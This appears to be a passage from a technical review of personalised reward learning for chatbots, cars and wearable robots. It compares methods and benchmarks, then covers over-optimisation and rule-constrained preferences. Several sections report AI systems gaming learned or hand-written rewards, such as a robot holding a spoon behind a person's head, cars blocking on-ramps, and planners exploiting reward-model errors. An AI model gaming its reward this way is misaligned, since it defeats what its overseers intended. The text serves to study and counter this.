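The first term rewards accurate predictions of the user's answers. In the second, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises the encoder for departing from one standard distribution. This keeps users with similar answers close together, so a new user is likely to fall in a region where the reward model works. Because the encoder gives a distribution and not a single point, the system can also estimate its uncertainty about the user and choose its next question accordingly.

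Because the scale of the reward is unknown, the rewards Poddar and colleagues learned for two users could have very different scales, which made it hard to train one policy to serve both. They added a pairwise classifier that keeps every user's rewards within the same bounds.

#### Low-rank models

A different approach comes from recommender systems. A table of 1,000 people's ratings of 10,000 films has 10 million entries to fill in. If every person's ratings are a mixture of the same five patterns, the whole table can be calculated from five numbers per person and five per film, or 55,000 in total. Mathematicians call such a table low-rank.

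*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies this to chatbots. There are too many possible replies to list, so a network computes the five or so basic rewards for any reply, and each user has a set of mixing weights. The shared-features method, which a separate team developed at about the same time, has almost the same structure. One difference is that LoRe's mixing weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so a user who dislikes what one basic reward favours can be represented only if another basic reward favours the opposite.

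PAL, a method that Bose and colleagues use for comparison, also describes each user as a mixture, but of typical users rather than reward functions. The mixture defines the user's ideal point, and replies closer to that point get a higher reward. This suits preferences that peak at a middle value, such as a preferred walking speed.

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) also use weighted basic rewards. Training is unstable because the basic rewards and the users' weights are multiplied together, so many different combinations fit the data equally well. To stabilise it, they start from a standard decomposition of the table of answers and penalise large weights. To reduce the number of questions, their system, PReF, shows each new user the pair whose predicted answer is most uncertain given their answers so far. Fifteen questions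 chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Using more than about six basic rewards brought little further improvement.

In a test with simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with two other methods on a scale where 50% is chance:

| Answers from the new user | PReF | Variational preference learning | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
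| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

The encoder did slightly better after five answers but gained nothing from the last ten. Bose and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own tests. Fitting weights seems better for someone who will keep answering, such as an exoskeleton owner, and an encoder is reasonable for someone who will answer five questions and stop.

#### Learning where to start

With very few answers, the result depends heavily on the weights from which the fitting begins. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use meta-learning to find a good starting point. During training, they imitate the arrival of a new user again and again:

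1. Take one user and hide 90% of that person's answers.
2. Starting from the shared weights, take one small step that improves the predictions for the visible 10%.
3. Test the adjusted weights on the hidden answers.
4. Change the shared starting weights, and the basic rewards, so that the same small step would have worked better.

This procedure trains the weights to become good after a small adjustment, whereas ordinary training would make them good on average. Cai and colleagues also give more influence in step 4 to users whose hidden answers the model predicted badly. When they fitted each user's weights without meta-learning, accuracy for new users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%.

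#### A map of styles for robots

Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey (2024) let users choose a robot's style from a map instead of answering most of the questions. Their system, PECAN, learns from demonstrations of several tasks in different styles and places the styles in a small continuous space. A user clicks on a point in this space, and the robot applies that style to every task it knows. For example, if the point represents defensive driving, the car slows down, overtakes and merges defensively.

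This could save a passenger many comparisons, since one click covers situations they would otherwise judge separately. But the map contains only demonstrated styles and styles that lie between them. One click is also enough only if a person wants the same style everywhere, and the students in Basu and colleagues' simulator preferred different styles for different manoeuvres.

### Testing the methods on real people's answers

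The strongest results for these methods come from simulated users. PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models, is a harder test because real people chose the replies they preferred. Bose and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both used it. Both kept only people with at least six conversations, trained on a random half of them, and tested on the other half after a few answers from each person. Both also repeated the experiment 20 times with different random halves. Their results for the new users were very different:

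| Method | Accuracy in Bose and colleagues' test | Accuracy in Cai and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 61.0% | 64.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.2% | 64.0% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% |
| Meta-learning | Not tested | 64.9% |

In the first test, LoRe beats the pooled model by 10 points, and in the second it loses by about one. Each team's method came first in its own test. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not all. Until someone reconciles the two results, the safest conclusion is that a few answers from a real person improve predictions only slightly. Even the winning margin in the second test is less than one point, or one point if meta-learning starts from a newer base model.

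People's inconsistency limits how accurately any method can predict their choices. In the small study described earlier, people repeated only 68% of their choices between chatbot answers, which implies that they picked their favourite about 80% of the time. Even a perfect model of each person would therefore predict only about 80% of their choices. If PRISM's participants were similarly consistent, the pooled model had closed only 37 to 47% of the gap between chance and 80% in the two tests, so inconsistency alone does not explain why personalising gained so little.

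Results with real raters also improved when each rater answered more questions. Cai and colleagues used a dataset of people comparing summaries of Reddit posts and found that, with 50 answers from each new user, LoRe reached 68.6% and meta-learning 69.0%, still only slightly better than the 67.8% for pooling.

#### When there is something to personalise

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for such small gains. They measured how much the users in each of three datasets disagreed, then compared eight methods on those datasets.

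| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which at least 30% of users departed from the majority | How often a majority vote matched each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Invented characters with opposite tastes | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight existing reward models | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | Five paid annotators | 27% | 81–87% |

Personalisation can improve on a pooled model by at most the gap between that model's accuracy and the consistency of each person's choices. For the Reddit annotators, a majority vote matches more than 80% of each person's choices, which leaves almost no gap. As expected, nearly all the methods performed about equally well on that dataset. Where users strongly disagreed with each other, accuracy differed by up to 36% between methods.

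One of the simplest methods, training a separate reward model for each user, came second on all three datasets. The best method, which combined a shared model with a learned code for each user, improved on it by up to 6%. But each of these users had supplied thousands of answers. With 30 to 300 answers from a new user in Personal-LLM, a meta-learning method called GPO came close to a separate model trained on about 100,000 answers. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user was hardly better than pooling everyone's answers. A car that used this method would probably have the same problem, because two people who agree on ten questions can easily disagree on another.

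This suggests that a developer should measure how much people disagree before building anything, which only requires having many people judge the same pairs. If the majority's choice predicts nearly everyone's answers as well as they predict their own, a personalised model cannot improve the predictions.

#### Damage to safety and reasoning

Personalising a reward model can also make it worse at judging qualities that do not depend on taste. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that was already good at identifying safe and well-reasoned replies and trained it further on one user's answers at a time. They tested the results on RewardBench, a standard set of pairs in which one reply is clearly better. Accuracy on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% after training on the two datasets with strong disagreement, but hardly changed after training on the Reddit summaries.

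They measured this loss only for separate models, in which training on one person's answers can change the whole network. A method that freezes the shared network and fits only a few weights can cause harm in fewer ways, but it is not necessarily safe. If one of the learned features measures caution, a user who finds warnings tedious could give it a negative weight. Developers therefore have to decide which parts of a reward users may change, and they face the same decision when the reward controls a machine.

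#### A benchmark with one question per person

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed so that general quality should not reveal which of two replies a person would prefer. The test contains 2,830 questions on the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different person and paired with a list of what that person wanted the reply to cover. For each question, a language model produced one reply that followed the list and one written to avoid it. Human raters gave the replies that followed the list 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the person's wishes, and gave the others 1.4 to 1.5. Both kinds scored 4.3 or more for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though the replies that followed the list consistently scored somewhat higher.

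The best model tested, Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 2025, chose the right reply in 75.94% of the lifestyle questions and slightly less often in the other two areas. It had no information about the person, so its score measures how often the reply that suits the person is also the one most people would prefer, rather than how well the model personalises. When the researchers gave the same model the list of wishes, it was right 98 to 99% of the time, so the difficulty lies in finding out what somebody wants rather than in applying it.

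Reward models built for personalisation mostly did worse. With an eight-billion-parameter base model and no user profiles, variational preference learning scored 58 to 67%, GPO 59 to 68% and PAL 49 to 51%, which is about chance. Adding a profile made from the person's earlier questions improved 12 of 15 results, but no score exceeded 71%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model on a smaller base model scored 69 to 71%, and adding a profile lowered its scores slightly.

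These figures are a limited test of the methods, which were designed to learn a user's taste from earlier comparisons. The benchmark has only one question per person, so there are no earlier comparisons to learn from, and Ma and colleagues had to rebuild the methods to work from profiles. In PAL, for example, a network now estimates the user's mixture from recent posts. The researchers also trained the models on a different collection of conversations. The benchmark does show that a person's past questions are a poor substitute for their answers. General-purpose models did worse when they received the raw profile, and recovered only when a separate program first turned it into a list of likely wishes.

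For a car, the equivalent of a profile might be a passenger's travel history. It would show where the passenger goes and how often, but probably reveal little about how much speed they would give up for a smoother ride around bends.

### Who gets the worse model

A method can do well on average while failing a minority of users. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) separated users with common tastes from users with rare ones in two datasets. Judging by its averages, users with rare tastes supplied about 15% of the test comparisons.

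| Method | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 57% | 88% | 31% | 79% |
| Variational preference learning | 50% | 87% | 31% | 77% |
| GPO | 34% | 89% | 34% | 78% |
| Extra weight for the minority | 73% | 90% | 73% | 76% |
| PAFO | 75% | 91% | 74% | 79% |

An accuracy of 31% is worse than chance because the model regularly predicts the majority's choice for users who want the opposite. Two of the methods designed to personalise did no better for the minority on Personal-LLM than pooling did, and one, GPO, did much worse, although GPO adapted well to a new user in Dong and colleagues' test on the same dataset.

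The network fits the majority's tastes best, even though it could represent everyone else's, because the training objective adds up the losses over all answers. If 85% of the answers come from people with similar tastes, predicting those answers correctly reduces the total loss most.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to train a model on all the data, then train a copy of it further for each minority group. They then train a single model to reproduce, for each comparison, the difference in reward that the relevant group's model gives between the two options. This final model does not need the user's group as an input. Compared with training one model on the pooled data, it improved accuracy for the minority by 18 points on Personal-LLM and 43 on DSP. Accuracy for the majority rose by 3 points on Personal-LLM and stayed the same on DSP.

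However, the training requires group labels. If nobody has noticed that a small group of passengers gets sick on gentle, winding routes but not on fast, straight ones, there is no specialist to learn from. Simply giving the minority's answers extra weight achieved most of the same gain, though results were somewhat worse for the majority on DSP. This method needs the same labels.

Cai and colleagues pay more attention to any user whose answers are hard to predict, which avoids the need for labels. On PRISM, this raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users only slightly, from 37.2% to 37.9%. These figures are hard to interpret because some users will score badly by luck. If a model were right 65% of the time for every user and each had ten test comparisons, the lowest tenth would still score about 37%. It would be fairer to identify the hard-to-predict users from one set of answers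 and test the model on another.

#### How a crowd can outvote one passenger

Other people's answers can help the car learn most passengers' preferences faster, but they can also slow its learning about a few. In the three-candidate example, the car began by treating the three kinds of passenger as equally likely. Suppose data from earlier passengers show that 79% care only about the gap to the car ahead, 20% care about speed and gap equally, and 1% care only about speed. The car can use these shares as its starting belief instead.

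Starting from the population's shares clearly helps with a typical passenger. If someone who cares about the gap picks drive B once, the car assigns the right candidate a probability of 86%, compared with 51% from the equal start. The car takes longer to learn about a passenger who cares only about speed. That passenger has to choose drive A seven times in a row before the right candidate becomes the most probable, compared with once from the equal start.

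A simple compromise is to start from a blend of 90% population shares and 10% equal shares. The speed lover then needs four answers instead of seven, while the probability given to the gap lover type after one answer falls only from 86% to 83%. Four answers are still a third of what many users will give, but the passenger's answers can at least outweigh the population shares within one session.

Training a separate model for each user avoids the problem entirely. In Dong and colleagues' tests, separate models preserved the preferences of a Personal-LLM user who agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time, while the best shared method preserved them only partly. But separate models need far more answers than most people will provide. A system could start with a shared model and move towards a separate one as a user's answers accumulate, especially if the shared model keeps predicting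 that user's choices badly.

### How far simulated users can stand in for people

These methods need several answers from each of many people, with different people judging the same pairs, and real datasets seldom provide this. PRISM has no pairs that more than one person judged. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate the participants, adding about 50 opinions for each prompt. Other researchers use reward models or formulas in place of real users.

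Simulated users are easier to predict than people. They never get tired, and Dong and colleagues point out that they are perfectly consistent by design. Their tastes also tend to have the form that the method assumes. Bose and colleagues created 2,000 users by mixing ten reward models in different proportions, then used them to test LoRe, which describes users as mixtures of reward functions. LoRe correctly predicted 93% of the choices of simulated users it had not trained on, compared with 86% for the pooled model. For real PRISM participants, it correctly predicted between 63% and 71% of choices.

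Barreto and colleagues faced the same difficulty, since their invented users scored replies with a weighted sum, as their model does. In a further test, they used existing reward models as the users. These had been trained on real people's answers, so their preferences did not come from the researchers' formula. They kept only pairs on which at least three of these users disagreed with the majority. With 50 answers from the new user, the researchers' method matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. However, each reward model reflects the average preferences of many people, and such averages differ less than individuals do. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with individuals, but personalisation gained little on PRISM, whose participants are individuals.

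Simulation has been more convincing for finding the ways in which people differ. Shenfeld and colleagues created 84 users, each with two traits, such as liking long or short replies, and had a language model answer as each of them. Their system learned a set of basic rewards from these answers alone. Another language model then labelled the rewards with phrases like "Informal vs. Formal".

They then recruited 28 volunteers. Each compared 15 pairs of replies so that the system could estimate their weights. They then compared 15 more pairs, each made up of GPT-4o's ordinary answer and a version adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers did not know that the task had two parts. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57 to 77%. This is close to the 62% that real participants gave the assistant trained on 1,000 simulated personas.

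So features learned from simulated people can be useful to real ones. But the volunteers compared adapted replies only with ordinary ones. If the system had learned to make a change that most people like, such as adding detail, volunteers could have preferred its replies even if it had learned nothing about them as individuals. Showing each volunteer some replies adapted to a different volunteer would test whether adapting to the individual mattered. A robot study could do the same by having each person also ride in a car tuned for someone else.

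Simulated users are likely to be least reliable for physical comfort. Language models are trained on far more text about how people differ in their taste for long or formal writing than about how a slightly later push from an exoskeleton feels at the ankle. Mo and colleagues wrote the formula that determines their simulated passengers' motion sickness, so a system trained on those passengers can learn only the differences that the formula contains. For an exoskeleton, a few answers from each of several hundred real wearers would probably be more informative than any number of answers from simulated ones.

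## Turning a learned reward into safe behaviour

Once the car has estimated Bob's reward function, it must use the estimate to decide how to drive. The simplest way is to keep a library of ready-made trajectories, score each one and follow the best. A planner instead generates new trajectories for the current situation, predicts where each would lead and chooses among them. Reinforcement learning does most of its computation before the drive, by training a policy on simulated trips until its actions earn a high reward.

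A library may hold fewer than 20 drives, while a planner can evaluate hundreds at every step and reinforcement learning can try millions. A larger search is more likely to find a drive that Bob would love, but also more likely to find one that the reward function overrates.

### How searching magnifies errors

Suppose the true rewards of different drives follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the car's estimate of each is off by a random error with the same distribution. If the car picks the drive with the highest estimate among 10, that estimate averages about 2.2, but the drive's true reward averages only 1.1. Among 1,000 drives, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. As the car considers more drives, it chooses better ones on average but overestimates their rewards by more.

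Random errors of this kind only waste part of the search. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that searching harder can also make the result worse. They worked with language models and replaced human judges with a reward model that had six billion adjustable numbers. They trained other, mostly much smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of replies that the original model had labelled. They then selected the replies that a trained model rated highest and scored them with the original model, whose score counted as the true reward. As they searched harder, the true reward rose and then fell, which researchers call **over-optimisation**.

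When the system picks the best of n replies, the true reward follows

true reward = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selected replies have moved from the usual ones (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). α sets the early gain and β the later harm. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen only for illustration, the formula gives:

| Replies to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
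| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The decline suggests that the errors are unevenly spread. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such failures as distribution shift, in which the optimiser uses the reward model in regions where the comparisons barely constrain it. The simulated robot that learned to hold a spoon behind a person's head, described earlier as a case of causal confusion, had found such a region.

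In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage from over-optimising the learned reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted preferences little better than chance. A common safeguard, penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point, had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early.

They did not find a clear formula for how the amount of data limits the search. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the search may use, the greatest possible gain is roughly proportional to

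√(the smaller of log M and K)

Once K exceeds log M, more searching brings no further gain and risks exploiting errors. The researchers tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The best achievable reward followed the formula closely, although a plain logarithm of M fitted almost as well. Since √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range, 500 times as many comparisons bring a modest improvement. The theory treats the rewards of different options as unrelated, so it doesn't set a precise limit for a car learning four weights. But it suggests that a system with only a few answers should limit how far it searches.

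### Over-optimisation in a robot planner

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured the same effect in simulated robots. Their planner starts from a cloned policy, which imitates the behaviour in the training data. At each step, it makes 256 noisy variations of that policy's plan and uses a learned reward to score each one over the next 20 steps. It then averages the variations, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and carries out the first action of the averaged plan. A gentle search spreads the weight across many variations, while a hard search gives nearly all of it to the one with the highest score.

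The planner could predict the results of its actions exactly, so bad predictions could not explain its failures.

| Task | Comparisons | True reward, gentler search | True reward, harder search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 2,000 from crowd workers | 480 | 262 |
| Opening a drawer | 500 from a program | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer | 2,000 from a program | 899 | 948 |
| Sliding a plate | 500 from a program | 950 | 436 |
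| Sliding a plate | 2,000 from a program | 977 | 319 |

Harder search improved the running robot's result from 884 to 980 when it used the true reward instead of the learned one. Learning the reward from more comparisons made hard search safe for the drawer task but not for the plate task.

The result was clearest when one of the researchers labelled 300 pairs of drawer clips without knowing which had the higher true reward. Excluding ties, 97.6% of the labels matched the true ranking. The gentlest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but harder searches left it shut in all 20. The cloned policy, without any search, opened it in all 10 runs. As in the causal-confusion tests, accurate predictions on ordinary pairs did not prevent failure. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar problem in a reward model that judges robots from images, where the evaluation hid errors in the cases that optimisation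 amplified.

Bakshi and Bose also prove how much a planner can guarantee:

guaranteed gain = gain in learned reward − σ × s

Here σ is the spread of the reward model's errors across the candidate plans, and s measures how unevenly the planner weights those plans. If it gives equal weight to the best k of N plans, s is √(N/k − 1). Suppose the learned scores of 256 plans follow a normal distribution with a spread of 1, and σ is 0.5:

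| Plans the planner uses | s | Gain in learned reward | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 64 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Best one | 16 | 2.8 | −5.2 |

The last figure is a worst case, in which the whole error falls on the plan that the planner picks. If σ is as large as the spread of the scores, no amount of searching can guarantee a gain.

The researchers turned this into a rule that limits the search. The planner estimates σ from 100 ranked pairs of its own candidate plans, and on a real robot a person would have to rank them. The rule kept 86 to 94% of the cloned policy's reward on the drawer and plate tasks. It was the safest remedy they tested, but not searching at all would have been better on these two tasks. The rule also cannot detect a bias that the reward model shares with the person who ranks the pairs. Collecting labels on the planner's own trajectories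 helped most, which supports the older practice of asking people about the latest behaviour throughout training.

### Correcting a hand-written reward

A hand-written reward can give the search some guidance where comparisons are missing. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep such a reward and learn only what to add to it:

reward = hand-written reward + learned correction

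The hand-written reward might be the negative distance from a robot's hand to an object. A neural network supplies the correction, and it is trained so that the sum of the two predicts people's answers under the Bradley–Terry model. The network can add or subtract at most 1 at each step, and the researchers rescale the hand-written reward to a similar size.

Combining the learned reward with a hand-written one made learning much less sensitive to wrong answers. When 10% of the answers were wrong, a simulated arm learned to press a button in 99% of attempts, compared with 16% for a method without the hand-written part. With 15% wrong, the figures were 46% and 2%. When five volunteers gave a total of 400 answers about a window-opening task, the combined reward again led to faster learning and more successes. In a test on a real arm, for which a program had supplied the answers, policies trained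 in simulation picked up and moved a block in 95% of attempts, while policies trained without a hand-written reward never succeeded.

However, the learned correction can override the hand-written reward. When Cao and colleagues reversed the reward's sign, so that it favoured the wrong behaviour, the robot still reached 100% success because the learned correction cancelled it out. This is useful when the engineer's formula is wrong, but a correction could also cancel a penalty for dangerous driving. Limiting the correction to 1 point per step in either direction doesn't prevent this. Suppose a dangerous manoeuvre incurs a single 10-point penalty. The corrections for two drives can differ by 2 points per step, so they can outweigh the penalty after six steps.

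Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, aim the correction at behaviour that the hand-written reward overrates. For example, a reward for high average speed might seem a good way to keep traffic moving, but it could teach cars to block the on-ramps of a motorway. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
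2. Ask a person to compare its behaviour with that of a trusted reference policy, which can be mediocre.
3. If the hand-written reward ranked the pair correctly, keep the correction for both trajectories close to zero.
4. If it ranked the pair wrongly, lower the reward of the rejected trajectory in preference to raising the reward of the other.

On simulated tasks known for such failures, the method found good policies with far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch required. It also did better than training a correction on preferences in the ordinary way, as Cao and colleagues do.

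### When the passenger prefers to break a rule

Better learning cannot help if the passenger really prefers something the car should not do. For example, Bob may want the car to roll slowly and illegally past a stop sign at an empty junction. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward function that can express many tastes but never ranks a drive that breaks the rules above one that follows them.

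The rules are written in **signal temporal logic**, a formal language for statements about measurements that change over time. The basic statements compare a measurement with a limit, and words such as "and", "always" and "eventually" combine them. Every statement has a **satisfaction score**, which is positive if the drive meets the statement and negative if it violates it, and the size of the score shows by how much.

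| Statement | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|
| Speed is at most 13 m/s | 13 − speed |
| P and Q | The smaller of the two scores |
| P or Q | The larger of the two scores |
| Always P | The lowest score of P at any moment |
| Eventually P | The highest score of P at any moment |
| Not P | Minus the score of P |

If a car travels at 10, 12 and then 11 m/s, the statement "speed is at most 13 m/s" scores 3, 1 and 2, which are the margins below the limit. "Speed is always at most 13 m/s" scores 1, the smallest margin during the drive.

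To represent a person's preferences, the researchers multiply the scores inside a formula by positive weights before taking their minimum or maximum. The weighted score of the whole formula is the reward function.

#### A stop-sign example

Suppose the rule requires a car to stop completely, stop before the line and stay within the speed limit. The weighted score is the smallest of three numbers: the score for stopping, w₁ times the distance in metres left before the line, and w₂ times the margin in m/s below the speed limit.

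"Speed is zero" means that the speed is at least zero and at most zero, so its score can never exceed zero, and every legal stop would get the same score. Karagulle and colleagues replace it with a yes-or-no statement that scores plus infinity if the car stops and minus infinity if it does not. The ranking of legal stops then depends on the other parts.

| Drive | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.25 | w₁ = 0.25, w₂ = 1 |
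|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 3 m before the line, 1 m/s below the limit | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Stops 1 m before the line, 4 m/s below the limit | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Stops 0.5 m past the line, 4 m/s below the limit | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| Rolls through without stopping | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |

The middle column of scores matches a passenger who prefers a slow approach, and the last column matches one who prefers to stop well before the line. A smaller weight makes a requirement matter more here because the smallest number determines the score.

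The weights change the order of the two legal drives but never rank an illegal one above them. Every weight is positive, so multiplying a score by it cannot change the score's sign. The smaller of two scores is positive only if both are, and the larger is positive if at least one is, so weighting doesn't change the sign of an "and", "or", "always" or "eventually" either. The score of the whole formula therefore has the same sign whatever the weights are.

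If Bob chooses the rolling stop over a legal one, no weights can reproduce that answer, so the system looks for the weights that match as many of his other answers as possible.

#### The pilot study

The researchers tested the method in two simulated scenarios: stopping at a stop sign, and approaching a crossing with a pedestrian on it. In the second, the car had to stay behind the crossing until the pedestrian had gone and keep below a speed limit. Eight people aged 25 to 35 took part in each scenario. Each person compared 50 pairs of drives, all of which obeyed the rules. The system learned from 35 of each person's pairs and predicted the other 15, and the researchers repeated this with ten random splits. The system searched for the weights by trying 1,000 random combinations.

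| Method | Stop sign: correct predictions | Pedestrian: correct predictions | Legal drive ranked above illegal one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted logic | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% |

The last column comes from a separate test on 100 stop-sign pairs, with reward functions learned from one participant's answers. The two ordinary methods had seen only legal drives, so they had no evidence about how to rank illegal ones. After the researchers added 50 pairs, each with one illegal drive, to the training data, the two methods' results rose to 87% and 100%. Even the 100% result does not guarantee that the method will rank every future pair correctly.

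The study shows that the rules do not reduce predictive accuracy in these scenarios, but it exaggerates the safety advantage. A program could check every drive against the unweighted rules, discard the illegal ones and let an ordinary preference model rank the rest. This would also choose a legal drive every time. The weighted formula is more useful when a planner has to construct new drives, because it combines the rules and the passenger's preferences in one objective. The pilot study did not test that use.

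### Asking fewer questions and finding better weights

Participants found 50 comparisons tiring. In the 2024 paper *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues reduced the number to at most 12 by choosing each question for its information gain. This version of the method puts the weighted score into the Bradley–Terry model and keeps a probability distribution over randomly sampled weights. With simulated users, it typically needed 10 questions to reach 99% confidence, compared with about 25 with randomly chosen questions.

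Professional racing drivers recorded 17 legal drives for each of two scenarios, a pedestrian crossing and an overtaking manoeuvre. Eleven people then compared drives in an immersive simulator, which gave 21 usable sessions. The learned weights agreed with 94% of the answers used for learning and 79% of the answers to three further questions per session. Agreement on the further questions was 86% in the sessions that reached 99% confidence. These questions compared the top-ranked drive with the bottom-ranked one, the middle one and a random one, so some should have been easy.

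The formulas had to include some requirements that every sensible drive meets, such as limits on acceleration and jerk. These requirements do not make the car safer, but they add properties that people can weight differently.

One participant's fourth-favourite drive was so close to breaking a rule that a little random noise in its measurements made it break the rule. The noisy copy correctly dropped to last place. But a real car never follows its plan exactly, so it could break the rule even when the planned drive obeys it. An engineer could require drives to obey the rule by a minimum margin, measured with the unweighted score because the weights would change the margin's size.

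Trying random weights may also miss the combination that best fits the answers. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, for which solvers can prove that an answer is the best. The formula multiplies unknown weights together, which a linear program does not allow. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, but only positive numbers have logarithms. The method therefore first removes the parts of the formula whose sign differs from that of the final score, since they cannot affect it. If the remaining scores are all negative, it uses their absolute values.

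In a simulated navigation test, a robot had to visit one of two areas and then a third, without entering a forbidden square. The system learned from five artificial preferences. Reversing one of them changed the robot's route, and reversing all five changed it again.

The other test predicted finishing orders in Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula covered starting position, lap times, pit stops, the gap to the car ahead and laps completed. The system learned the weights from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races and predicted the 2025 result. Without cars that failed to start or finish, it ordered 92.9% of the training pairs correctly, compared with an average of 86.7% for random weights selected on the same data. On the 2025 race, it scored 81.7% and the random method 82.5%. With those cars included, it did better than the random method on the 2025 race, at 85.3% compared with 78.8%. The solver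 stopped after four hours, so the weights may not be the best possible even for the training data. Choosing the right factors for the formula seems more important than optimising the weights further. When the researchers left out lap times, accuracy on the 2025 race with all cars fell to 65%.

### What the rules leave out

An expert has to write the formulas, and a formula covers only what an engineer can define and the car can measure. The rule "stay behind the crossing while a pedestrian is on it" gives no protection if the camera misses the pedestrian. "Don't intimidate cyclists" is much harder to express as a set of limits.

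The guarantee also covers only the ranking of legal drives above illegal ones. In an emergency, every available drive may break some rule, and the passenger's weights then determine which rule the car breaks. Suppose one drive stops 0.5 m past the line and another stops in time but exceeds the speed limit by 1 m/s. With a weight of 1 on overrunning the line and 0.25 on speeding, their scores are −0.5 and −0.25, so the car would speed. Swapping the weights changes the scores to −0.125 and −1, so the car would overrun the line. A passenger's answers about comfortable stops should not determine that choice, and a separate, fixed order of priorities for emergencies would be safer.

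For many products, simpler limits may be enough. A manufacturer can check every drive in a small library in advance, and choosing from so few drives also leaves little room to exploit the reward function. But a library only covers the situations its designers prepared for.

Another option is to let preferences change only a few settings, each within a fixed range, much as exoskeleton trials limit the torque. These limits hold whatever the system learns, and they are easier to check than a reward function. This approach also avoids the loss of safety that can come from retraining a whole language model on personal data.

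Limiting each setting to its own range can still allow dangerous combinations. Suppose the passenger's answers can set the speed between 20 and 30 m/s and the gap to the car ahead between 30 and 60 m, and a safe gap is at least 1.5 seconds of travel. A 30 m gap is enough at 20 m/s, but the car needs 45 m at 30 m/s, so the top speed with the smallest gap is unsafe even though both settings are within their ranges. Raising the minimum gap to 45 m would fix this but would also forbid safe choices at lower speeds. Requiring the gap in metres to be at least 1.5 times the speed in m/s allows exactly the safe combinations, and the car can enforce this rule without learning any weights.

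## What trials with users have found

In a simulation, researchers set the true weights, so they can check the learned weights against them. A real person's weights are unknown, so trials with people have to judge the learned reward indirectly. The Fetch-robot study measured whether its questions were easy, and the stop-sign study predicted choices between simulated drives. Wearable robots allow the most direct test, because the wearer physically feels every option and can then walk with the setting the system has chosen.

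### Ways to check a learned preference

The most common test is to have people compare the learned setting with random ones, without telling them which is which. If a person never makes mistakes, a setting that is better than 80% of the alternatives will win 80% of these comparisons. A high win rate therefore shows that the learned setting is good, but not that it is the best one.

Users may prefer a system's setting to a random one even if the system has learned nothing about them as individuals. Suppose a device has one adjustable timing on a scale from 0 to 100, and everybody's ideal lies between 40 and 60. A manufacturer who fixes every device at 50 is off by 5 points on average. A random setting suits a typical user better only if it lands within 5 points of that user's ideal, so a typical user would prefer the fixed setting about 90% of the time.

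A harder check is to ask the person to choose between the learned setting and an altered copy of it. If they pick the copy, either the system got the setting wrong or they could not feel the change. Researchers can also repeat the whole procedure to see whether it ends at the same setting, although a method that always starts from the same point may repeat the same mistake. They can also measure a physical outcome, such as how much energy the wearer uses, which is objective but reflects preference only if people like the settings that save energy.

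### Choosing a gait for Atalante

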